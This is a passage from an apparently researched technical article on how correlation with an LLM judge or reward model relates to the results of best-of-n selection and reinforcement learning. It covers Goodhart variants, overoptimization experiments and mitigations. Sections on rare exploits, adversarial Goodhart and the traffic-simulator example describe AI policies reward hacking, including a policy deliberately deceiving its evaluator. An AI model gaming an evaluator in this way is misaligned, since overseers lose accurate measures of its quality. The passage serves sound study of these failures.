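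Landesberg attributes the ties to coarse scoring, because the judge used only about 20 different values. The study's own simulation suggests that the number of values matters less than how the judge uses them. With the judge's noise held fixed, moving from continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. (With 5 levels, it was 40.8%.)

Judges' scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), two judge models, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10 even to the rejected answer in each pair.

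When a judge model's scores for two answers tie, the model may still have information about which answer is better. Before it prints a score, a language model assigns a probability to each possible score. Suppose it puts 90% on 8 and 10% on 9 for one answer, and 60% on 8 and 40% on 9 for another. The most probable score is 8 for both, but the averages are 8.1 and 8.4. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that single scores can lose such differences, and uses a score based on the whole distribution instead.

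Breaking ties helps only if the finer scores track quality. On 500 prompts, Landesberg had the judge score each answer five times and averaged the scores. Ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points.

Rescaling a judge's scores does not help it choose the best answer if the rescaling preserves their order, because the same answer stays on top and tied answers stay tied. Landesberg fitted such a rule to each of five judges so that their scores would match the reference more closely. Global correlation rose by 23% on average, but the judges became no better at choosing answers, with recovery falling by 0.3 percentage points.

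### Other judges and other sets of answers

Landesberg repeated the best-of-4 test with five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

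Every judge had a lower correlation within prompts than globally. But global correlation puts the five judges in the table in the same order as recovery does, while within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Someone who only wanted the best of these judges for these answers could have relied on the global figure.

Landesberg's main test mostly compared answers from different models or system prompts, so its results may not carry over to best-of-n as teams usually run it, with all the answers drawn from one model. In a pilot where all four answers came from one model, GPT-4.1-mini had a global correlation of 0.70, higher than in the table, but its recovery was 2.2%. That 2.2% is a rough figure, because the pilot covered only 24 prompts and took its reference scores from GPT-5.2.

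On 512 math problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, only 30% of the variance in the labels was between problems. Differences in prompt averages could therefore raise the global correlation less, and the two correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30. Recovery was 30%.

Recovery also depends on which answers are in the test. Each Chatbot Arena prompt had a fifth answer that a model had written to be deliberately bad. Including it raised the global correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the other four apart. This is the same outlier problem as in the translation contests. The test answers need to resemble the ones that the judge will choose among.

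Landesberg tested single choices by a fixed judge and trained no models. Reinforcement learning that compares several answers to one prompt should face the same problem, since the prompt average cancels there too. But we can't tell from these experiments how much a weak within-prompt correlation would slow or misdirect such training.

### Comparing answers in pairs

One remedy is to show the judge two answers together and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery in best-of-2 rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When separate scoring had tied two answers that the reference did not, GPT-5 almost always chose one in direct comparison, and 78.5% of those choices were correct.

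The 61.2% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included the deliberately bad answer, and the judge was almost always right about those. The comparison between the two methods is still fair, since both were tested on the same pairs.

The results for best-of-4 conflict. On 3,741 prompts, ranking the answers by the available comparisons gave a recovery of 51.3%, against 20.7% for separate scores. But almost none of those prompts had all six possible comparisons. When Landesberg ran all six, direct comparison gave a lower recovery than separate scoring, at 12.3% against 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and 68.6% against 79.8% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. It also used more than twice as many tokens.

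These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% with separate scores is hard to reconcile with its 21.0% in the main test. The safest conclusion is that direct comparison can recover information lost to ties, but a team that plans to use it for best-of-4 has to test it there.

### When global correlation is the right figure

Global correlation suits decisions that compare answers to different prompts. For example, a team filtering translations for training might keep every translation that scores above a threshold, whatever its source sentence. Perrella and colleagues point out that only a correlation over all translations at once tests whether a metric can judge absolute quality in this way.

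Even the source-only metric would be somewhat useful as a filter. It would remove bad translations by removing hard sentences, which might leave the team with too few hard sentences to train on. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) tests translation metrics separately for filtering and for choosing among translations of one sentence. It reports precision (the share of accepted translations that are good) and recall (the share of good translations that are accepted) instead of a correlation.

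Landesberg also considers global agreement to be often appropriate for comparing whole models over many prompts. System-level agreement matches that comparison more closely, because each prompt's average score cancels out when every model answers the same prompts.

Because random errors average out over many prompts, a weak judge can rank whole models well and still be nearly useless for best-of-n. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiments, raw scores from the small model GPT-4.1-nano ordered 90.9% of system pairs the same way as the reference. However, one of the five systems was deliberately bad, which made four of the ten pairs easy. When Landesberg used GPT-4.1-nano to choose among answers to one prompt, with GPT-5.2 as the reference, GPT-4.1-nano's recovery was 2%.

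## Why a high correlation does not guarantee a good result after optimization

GPT-5's weak results at best-of-4 came partly from a correlation that mostly reflected differences between prompts. Even on a single prompt, where those differences play no role, an evaluator's top-scoring answer can be bad when its scores correlate at 0.9 with true quality, because the correlation barely reflects how good the very highest-scoring answers are.

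### When more correlation is always better

In one standard model, the defender of correlation is right. Let P be an answer's proxy score and Q its true quality, both in standard deviations from their averages. Suppose they are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve and average quality rises in a straight line with the score. Then

Q = rP + √(1 − r²) · Z,

where r is the correlation and Z is standard normal noise unrelated to P. As in the bell-curve case for recovery, choosing by P brings r times the gain of perfect selection, so the chosen answer's expected quality is r times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

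| n | Expected maximum | Expected true quality, r = 0.5 | Expected true quality, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.92 |

In this model optimization never does harm, and an evaluator with a higher correlation is better at every n.

Selecting the top-scoring answers lowers the correlation between score and quality among them. With r = 0.9 across all answers, the restriction-of-range formula gives a correlation of 0.54 within the top-scoring 1%, yet the average quality of those answers is 2.4 standard deviations above the overall mean. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this pattern benign and proves that, when score and true quality are jointly normal, the correlation above a threshold shrinks to zero as the threshold rises, while true quality keeps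 growing. A low correlation among optimized outputs is therefore not by itself evidence of harm.

Some experiments fit the normal model well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) assume that the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve, and that the proxy is learned from M noisy comparisons between answers. They prove that a policy at most K nats from the original can gain at most σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of quality. The gain also has a second limit, which grows with the square root of log M. To test this, they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The predicted curves fitted the results with an R² of 97% to 99%. But the large reward model also supplied the "true" quality, so the experiment could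 not detect answers that fool both models.

### Rare exploits

In a slightly changed version of the normal model, 99.9% of answers stay as they were, with r = 0.9, and the other 0.1% are exploits, each with a proxy score of 5 and a true quality of −3. An exploit might be a fluent answer with an invented citation that the evaluator can't check. The numbers are made up for illustration.

The exploits hardly change the correlation:

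- The average of P × Q is 0.999 × 0.9 − 0.001 × 15 = 0.884.
- The variance of P is 0.999 + 0.001 × 25 = 1.024.
- The variance of Q is 0.999 + 0.001 × 9 = 1.008.
- The correlation is 0.884/√(1.024 × 1.008) = 0.87. (The averages of P and Q are now 0.005 and −0.003, too small to matter.)

Pairwise accuracy changes even less, from 85.6% to 85.5%, because only one pair in 500 includes an exploit.

If one in 1,000 answers is an exploit, a team that has people rate 500 random answers has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of finding no exploits. In that case, it would measure a correlation of about 0.9. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one exploit, it would need about 3,000 rated answers.

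Best-of-n finds exploits much more efficiently. An ordinary answer scores above 5 about once in 3.5 million draws, so best-of-n almost always picks an exploit if the sample contains one. The expected quality of the chosen answer is therefore the chance of no exploit times the ordinary result, minus 3 times the chance of an exploit.

| n | Chance of an exploit | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
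| 16 | 1.6% | 0.984 × 1.59 − 0.016 × 3 = 1.52 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.905 × 2.26 − 0.095 × 3 = 1.76 |
| 500 | 39% | 0.606 × 2.73 − 0.394 × 3 = 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.368 × 2.92 − 0.632 × 3 = −0.82 |

Quality peaks at about 1.8 near n = 65. By n = 1,000 it has fallen to 0.8 standard deviations below the average of the unoptimized answers. The average proxy score rises from 1.8 at n = 16 to 4.4 at n = 1,000, so a team that watched only the proxy would think quality was improving.

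Choosing the evaluator with the higher correlation can also be a mistake. At n = 1,000, a jointly normal evaluator with a correlation of 0.5 and no exploits would give a quality of 1.62, far better than this evaluator, whose correlation is 0.87. At n = 16, the jointly normal evaluator would do worse, with a quality of 0.88 against 1.52 for this one.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result of best-of-n depends in general on q(u), the average true quality of answers at percentile u of the proxy score. The chosen answer's percentile has density n·u^(n−1), so its expected quality is the integral of q(u)·n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1. More samples never reduce expected quality if q never falls as u rises, but they may if q falls near the top. In the exploit example, q rises until the 99.9th percentile and then drops to −3.

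Gui and colleagues also prove that the curve of quality against n has no more turning points than q. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a stronger theorem, that quality changes direction at most once as n grows for any bounded true reward. The exploit example is a counterexample, even if we cap true quality at some large value to make it bounded. With millions of samples, some ordinary answers score above 5 and beat the exploits, so quality rises again. To guarantee at most one turn in quality, we also need to assume that q has at most one turning point.

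### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The normal model and the exploit example show different kinds of failure, although people often call both Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

Regressional Goodhart happens whenever a proxy is the goal plus noise, because selecting for a high score also selects for high noise. In the normal model, which is one example, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers at r = 0.5 has an expected proxy score of 3.24 but an expected quality of only 1.62, which is disappointing but still better than no selection. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant of Goodhart to beat, using Bayes' rule. Here that means multiplying each score by r, which corrects the estimate of quality but doesn't change which answer is chosen.

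Extremal Goodhart happens when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Sometimes the proxy was a simplification that worked only over the ordinary range. In other cases the relationship changes beyond some threshold, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime. The exploit example is of this second kind, with the threshold at the 99.9th percentile. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because it doesn't show up in typical outputs.

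Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Optimizing for the reward then produces longer answers that are no better. In Manheim and Garrabrant's stricter usage, training can cause this variant because it changes how the model writes, but best-of-n can't because it only selects among existing answers.

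In adversarial Goodhart, an agent exploits the metric for its own ends. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says that the models it tested were probably too weak to do this, and that its results might not carry over to stronger ones.

The exploit example would fall into a different category if a team trained the policy on the evaluator's scores. With best-of-n, each sample still has the original 0.1% chance of being an exploit. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever scores well, so the policy could learn to write exploits most of the time. That would be causal Goodhart, or adversarial Goodhart if the policy was deliberately deceiving the evaluator.

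### What a correlation does guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines an r-correlated proxy as a reward that has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward on the outputs of a base policy, the model before optimization. It defines reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimized for such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. By this definition, best-of-1,000 in the exploit example is reward hacking, but best-of-500 isn't, even though it is much worse than best-of-65.

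One example is a traffic simulator in which a policy controls a few of the cars. When the cars drive as people do, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed is a correlated proxy for commute time. A policy trained to raise average speed used its cars to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic then flowed freely, but the cars on the ramps remained stuck.

Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower bound on true reward. The proof uses D = P − rQ, where P and Q are measured in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. Under that policy, D has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².

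Let w be the number of times more probable optimization has made an output. The average of D over the optimized outputs equals the average of wD over the original ones. Because D averages 0 there, it also equals the average of (w − 1)D. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average of D² is 1 − r². The average of (w − 1)² is the chi-squared divergence, χ², another measure of how far the outputs have moved. Therefore

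proxy gain − r × true gain ≤ √((1 − r²)χ²),

which rearranges to

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

For best-of-n, w = n·u^(n−1). The average of w² is n²/(2n − 1), so χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, as *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives. As with KL divergence, the true χ² can be lower if several outputs tie. The table applies the bound to the exploit example, where r = 0.87.

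| | n = 16 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain | 1.79 | 4.30 |
| χ², at most | 7.26 | 499 |
| √((1 − r²)χ²) | 1.33 | 11.0 |
| Guaranteed true gain | 0.53 | −7.7 |
| Actual true gain | 1.5 | −0.8 |

At n = 16, the correlation guarantees an improvement of about half a standard deviation, which is a third of the actual gain. Beyond about n = 45, it no longer guarantees any improvement, although quality peaks at a somewhat larger n. At n = 1,000, it guarantees only that quality falls by no more than 7.7 standard deviations.

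When proxy scores follow a bell curve, improvement is guaranteed only if the correlation is above 0.76 for best-of-16, 0.93 for best-of-100 and 0.99 for best-of-1,000. A correlation below the threshold doesn't mean that optimization will reduce quality. In the normal model with r = 0.9 and no exploits, the guarantee ends before n = 60, but quality keeps rising however large n gets.

The third premise, that agreement before the change does not limit the error after it, is therefore too strong as worded. A correlation limits the later error, but the limit loosens as the outputs move further from the original ones. In best-of-n, the penalty grows roughly with √n, while the proxy gain usually grows much more slowly. In reinforcement learning, χ² has no such formula, and it is infinite if the policy can produce any output that the base policy cannot.

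The bound can also miss real improvements. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards, but the bound doesn't guarantee an improvement for any policy it covers.

They recommend a χ² penalty during training instead of the usual KL penalty, because χ² rises much faster when a policy favors outputs that the base policy rarely writes. In their chatbot experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94. These results strongly support using some penalty but only weakly support χ² over KL, because the difference between the two is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs (0.27). However, the team chose each penalty's strength by the true reward it produced, which developers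 normally can't measure.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about a reward model's error. A low enough average error on the data guarantees low regret, which is the gap between a policy's true reward and the best achievable. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret, and a penalty for moving away from the original policy doesn't fully solve the problem. In the exploit example, exploits raise the average absolute difference between P and Q only from 0.357 to 0.364, yet best-of-1,000 by the proxy is about 4 standard deviations worse than best-of-1,000 by true quality.

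### Optimizing for the worst correlated reward

If a team knows only that its proxy has a correlation of r with true quality, it can prepare for the worst true quality that fits this description. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy in this way. For each policy they find the reward that would make it look worst among all rewards with the assumed correlation, and then improve the policy against that reward. If g is the proxy gain, the true gain in the worst case is

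r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

In the exploit example, this guarantees a gain of 0.57 at n = 16, slightly more than Laidlaw and colleagues' 0.53. Both bounds reach zero where g² = (1 − r²)χ². Liu and colleagues' formula is an exact minimum, so beyond that point some true quality with a correlation of r with the proxy gets worse under optimization, and r alone cannot guarantee an improvement.

The worst-case reward follows the proxy minus a multiple of w. For best-of-1,000, w is below 0.05 for 99% of answers and close to 1,000 for the very highest-scoring ones. The worst-case reward therefore tracks the proxy for almost all answers and drops sharply for the top-scoring few, much as quality does when exploits are rare.

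In tests that included the traffic simulator and a chatbot, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case rewards than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case comparison favors Liu and colleagues' method because it trains for that measure. Their method also needs a value for r, so they tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for a simulation of insulin dosing, with 0.4 for the chatbot.

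A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commute time. This assumption rules out many implausible worst cases, but this version lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features absent from training.

Another response is to repair the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, train a policy on the proxy, then collect preferences between its behavior and that of a reference policy. They use these preferences to learn a correction to the reward, and repeat the process. The correction mostly lowers rewards that were too high and leaves the rest alone. They reason that a badly flawed reward may be wrong about only a few situations. In the exploit example, correcting the scores of 0.1% of answers would raise the result of best-of-1,000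 from −0.8 to about 2.9.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Optimization can fail even without a separate class of exploits if the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error. A very high score is evidence of both high quality and a large error if the errors follow a bell curve. But if the errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not, an answer with a huge score almost certainly got it from a huge error, and its quality is probably average.

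*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the effect of selecting high-scoring answers depends on how heavy-tailed the scoring errors are. As the score threshold rises without limit, the average quality of the answers above it also rises without limit if the errors are independent of quality and sufficiently light-tailed, and if quality itself has no maximum. If the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed instead, average quality returns to the base model's average.

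A KL penalty may not help. Suppose the error in a proxy score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. These errors average 1,500, so a policy that produces them once in a thousand answers raises its average proxy score by about 1.5 points. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.013 nats, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2 sampling. The other 99.9% of its answers are the same as before, so true quality barely changes. With larger errors, a policy can raise its proxy score more while diverging even less.

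With a power-law error, the safe amount of selection can be very small. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) suggest a rough rule for such errors, which is to keep at least a fraction √(1/r² − 1) of the candidates, where r is the correlation. That is at least about half of them with a correlation of 0.9, and at least 14% with 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. Under the normal model, any amount of selection is safe with a correlation of 0.9.

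Gui and colleagues work out what happens to best-of-n as n grows, for true quality with a fixed minimum and maximum:

| Evaluator error | Expected true quality as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of quality | Rises toward the maximum |
| Laplace (a sharper peak and longer tails), independent of quality | Rises, then levels off below the maximum |
| Heavy-tailed, independent of quality | Eventually returns to the starting average |
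| Normal, with a larger spread for worse answers | Can end below the starting average |

In their simulations, a higher correlation delayed and softened the decline from heavy-tailed errors but did not prevent it.

The last row matters because real errors probably depend on quality. An evaluator may be accurate about good answers but erratic about bad ones, so that most of its extreme scores go to bad answers. In one simulation of this kind, quality declined even though the evaluator ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a heavy-tailed example in which the largest errors occur on the worst outputs. Optimization then drives true quality to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. Optimization can also fail without heavy-tailed errors, as in the earlier example, where each rare exploit overstates quality by exactly 8.

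Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model were close to a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it in 1% of outputs would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is mildly reassuring about the KL problem in those models. But light-tailed scores suggest, rather than prove, that the errors are light-tailed too, and Kwa and colleagues think that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

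### Assumptions that make correlation sufficient

Best-of-n does not lower average true quality at any n, however weak the positive correlation, as long as average true quality never falls as the proxy score rises. Joint normality is enough to meet this condition but is not necessary. Gui and colleagues show that the condition holds whenever the error is independent of quality and has a log-concave density, as the normal and Laplace distributions do.

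A correlation can't confirm any of these assumptions. Even a record of quality at every score level confirms them only for the range of scores it covers. Gui and colleagues prove that if two evaluators differ only in the top fraction δ of their scores, their best-of-n results differ by at most nδ times the range of quality. With δ = 0.1%, that limit is 1.6% of the range at n = 16, but at n = 1,000 it allows a difference as large as the whole range. Tests with a few dozen answers per prompt therefore can't show that an evaluator is reliable for much larger n.

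A team can instead stop optimizing while g² is still larger than (1 − r²)χ². This requires no assumption about the shape of the errors, but it does require a reliable estimate of r, and a sample of 500 can miss the exploits that lower r.

Gui and colleagues' data suggest that real evaluators seldom violate these assumptions at small n. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of them in programming. For three of the reward models, any amount of selection gave worse programming results than a random choice. Although high agreement proves little, low agreement was a useful warning sign, because ordinary ranking accuracy predicted which combinations would benefit from a cap on n about as well as Gui and colleagues'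 measure of the top scores did.

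## Experiments that track true quality as optimization increases

A correlation doesn't show whether true quality keeps rising, levels off or falls as a team optimizes harder against an evaluator. Finding out requires measuring true quality at many levels of optimization, and human raters are too expensive for that. Wei and Jia put the minimum at 10,000 judgments to detect a 1-point difference in translation quality, so measuring ten points on a curve for each of twelve evaluators would take 1.2 million. Most experiments therefore use a gold evaluator, a stronger model whose scores stand in for true quality.

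### The gold-evaluator design

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI introduced this design in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. It has five steps.

1. Choose a gold evaluator. Theirs was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences.
2. Use it to label data. A policy writes two answers to each prompt, and the answer with the higher gold score counts as the better one. The team made 100,000 such comparisons and held out a tenth of them for testing.
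3. Train a smaller proxy on the labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. Optimize the policy against the proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The gold score plays no part in this step.
5. Score the optimized outputs with both evaluators, and plot both scores against KL divergence.

As optimization increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The gold scores are in standard deviations, with the original policy's average set to 0.

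One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a confused answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold evaluator makes mistakes too.

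### The fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold score R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the optimization method. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the rise ends.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.) The gold score returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

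With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 148.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so in this example any n from 16 to 1,000 gives at least 90% of the possible gain. Quality would fall below the original policy's only after about 24 million samples.

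The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. The curve can't be right for very small d, because its slope goes to infinity as d approaches zero.

The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it successfully predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000.

In the jointly normal model, where more optimization never hurts, expected quality is roughly proportional to √(log n) and so to d, which gives the αd term in the formula. The −βd² term departs from that model. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy scores answers unlike those it was trained on.

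KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence both to reach its peak gold score and to pass it. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Teams can therefore infer little about a safe KL limit for reinforcement learning from one that is safe for best-of-n.

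### What moves the peak

With larger proxies, true quality peaked at a higher level and after more optimization. With reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every proxy size, while β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so the peak for one size was predictable from results at others.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold labels hardly better than chance. Repeating the data did not help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the average prediction loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 that guessing gives. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and clearly raised the gold score.

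The same experiments give some support for static checks. Proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons tended to do about equally well in best-of-1,000, whether they reached that loss through size or data. Gao and colleagues call this weak evidence. The proxies also shared an architecture and a source of labels, so the result may not apply to a choice between unrelated evaluators.

A larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better. Going from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters, the only two policy sizes tested, barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked or the gap between proxy and gold scores.

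A KL penalty in reinforcement learning worked like early stopping. It ended training at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence the gold score was the same as without a penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Refreshing the proxy during optimization should help more. Suppose a team divides the distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new proxy on the current policy's outputs before each round. If α and β stay the same and distances add up across rounds, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total exceeds the original formula by βd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this gain but did not test it.

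### Replications and ensembles

Other teams have found the same rise and fall with open models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced it with a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) made the design more realistic by flipping 25% of the gold labels, since human raters often disagree. Its proxies predicted the better answer in 60–75% of held-out pairs.

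They then trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and tested two cautious ways of combining their scores. One took the lowest score, and the other subtracted a penalty when the proxies disagreed. With either method, the gold score no longer fell in best-of-n, even at n = 12,500. Averaging the scores did not prevent a decline when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious ensembles still needed a small KL penalty to avoid the decline. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as strong and ended with a clearly lower gold score, as one would expect if a penalty mainly stops training early.

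An ensemble can only catch errors that its members don't share. These five members differed little except in their random seeds, and the gold evaluator could not reveal any error that all five had learned from its labels.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026. It combines their two limits on the gain, one set by the KL budget K and the other by the number of comparisons M:

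gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is again the standard deviation of quality and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a prompt. While K is the smaller term, the limit grows in proportion to √K, or d, like the rising part of the earlier curve. Once the data term is smaller, a larger KL budget can't raise the limit.

The recommended K is therefore close to log(pM). The divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons justify about ten times as many samples. A team can't use this rule to calculate n, because p is unknown for real prompts.

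In their tests, M ranged from 600 to 300,000, and they recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) was significantly better than log M. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the exact ones, the R² for √(log M) was still about 0.95 to 0.96.

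The returns to data therefore diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

The new formula describes the best achievable gain but doesn't explain why quality falls after the peak. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of quality from the data, and optimizing such an estimate never lowers expected quality, so declines must come from real proxies that fall short of this ideal. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so the formula remains untested for policy training. It is also untested for human preferences.

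### Training without a separate reward model

Some developers train a policy directly on preference pairs, which might seem to leave no proxy to overoptimize. The best-known method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It starts from the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty of strength c gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y)e^(r(y)/c), where π₀ is the original policy and r is the reward. Solving for the reward gives

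r(y) = c · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the policy until it predicts the preferences, so the policy contains an implicit reward model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each at seven penalty strengths. They used the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset in place of a gold score.

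This win rate also rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the models performed best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model started to decline almost at once, while the largest was more robust, especially with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But their formula for best-of-n, a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence, fitted about equally well. The data confirm that win rates rise and then fall, and they don't determine which of the two formulas is better.

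Rafailov and colleagues also checked how often each implicit reward model ranked preference pairs correctly. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relation to the policy's win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures; among IPO models of the same size, accuracy did not predict win rate. These results are stronger evidence against pairwise accuracy than the hump alone, because they cover many trained policies.

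One explanation is that DPO's training pairs don't prevent the policy from favoring answers that appear in none of them. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which the original policy considers equally likely. Two raters compare A and B and disagree about which is better. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the policy makes A and B equally likely. A policy that gives A and B 1% each and C 98% therefore has the same loss as one that gives A and B 50% each, even though no rater compared C with anything.

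### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons before scoring might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), using gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores.

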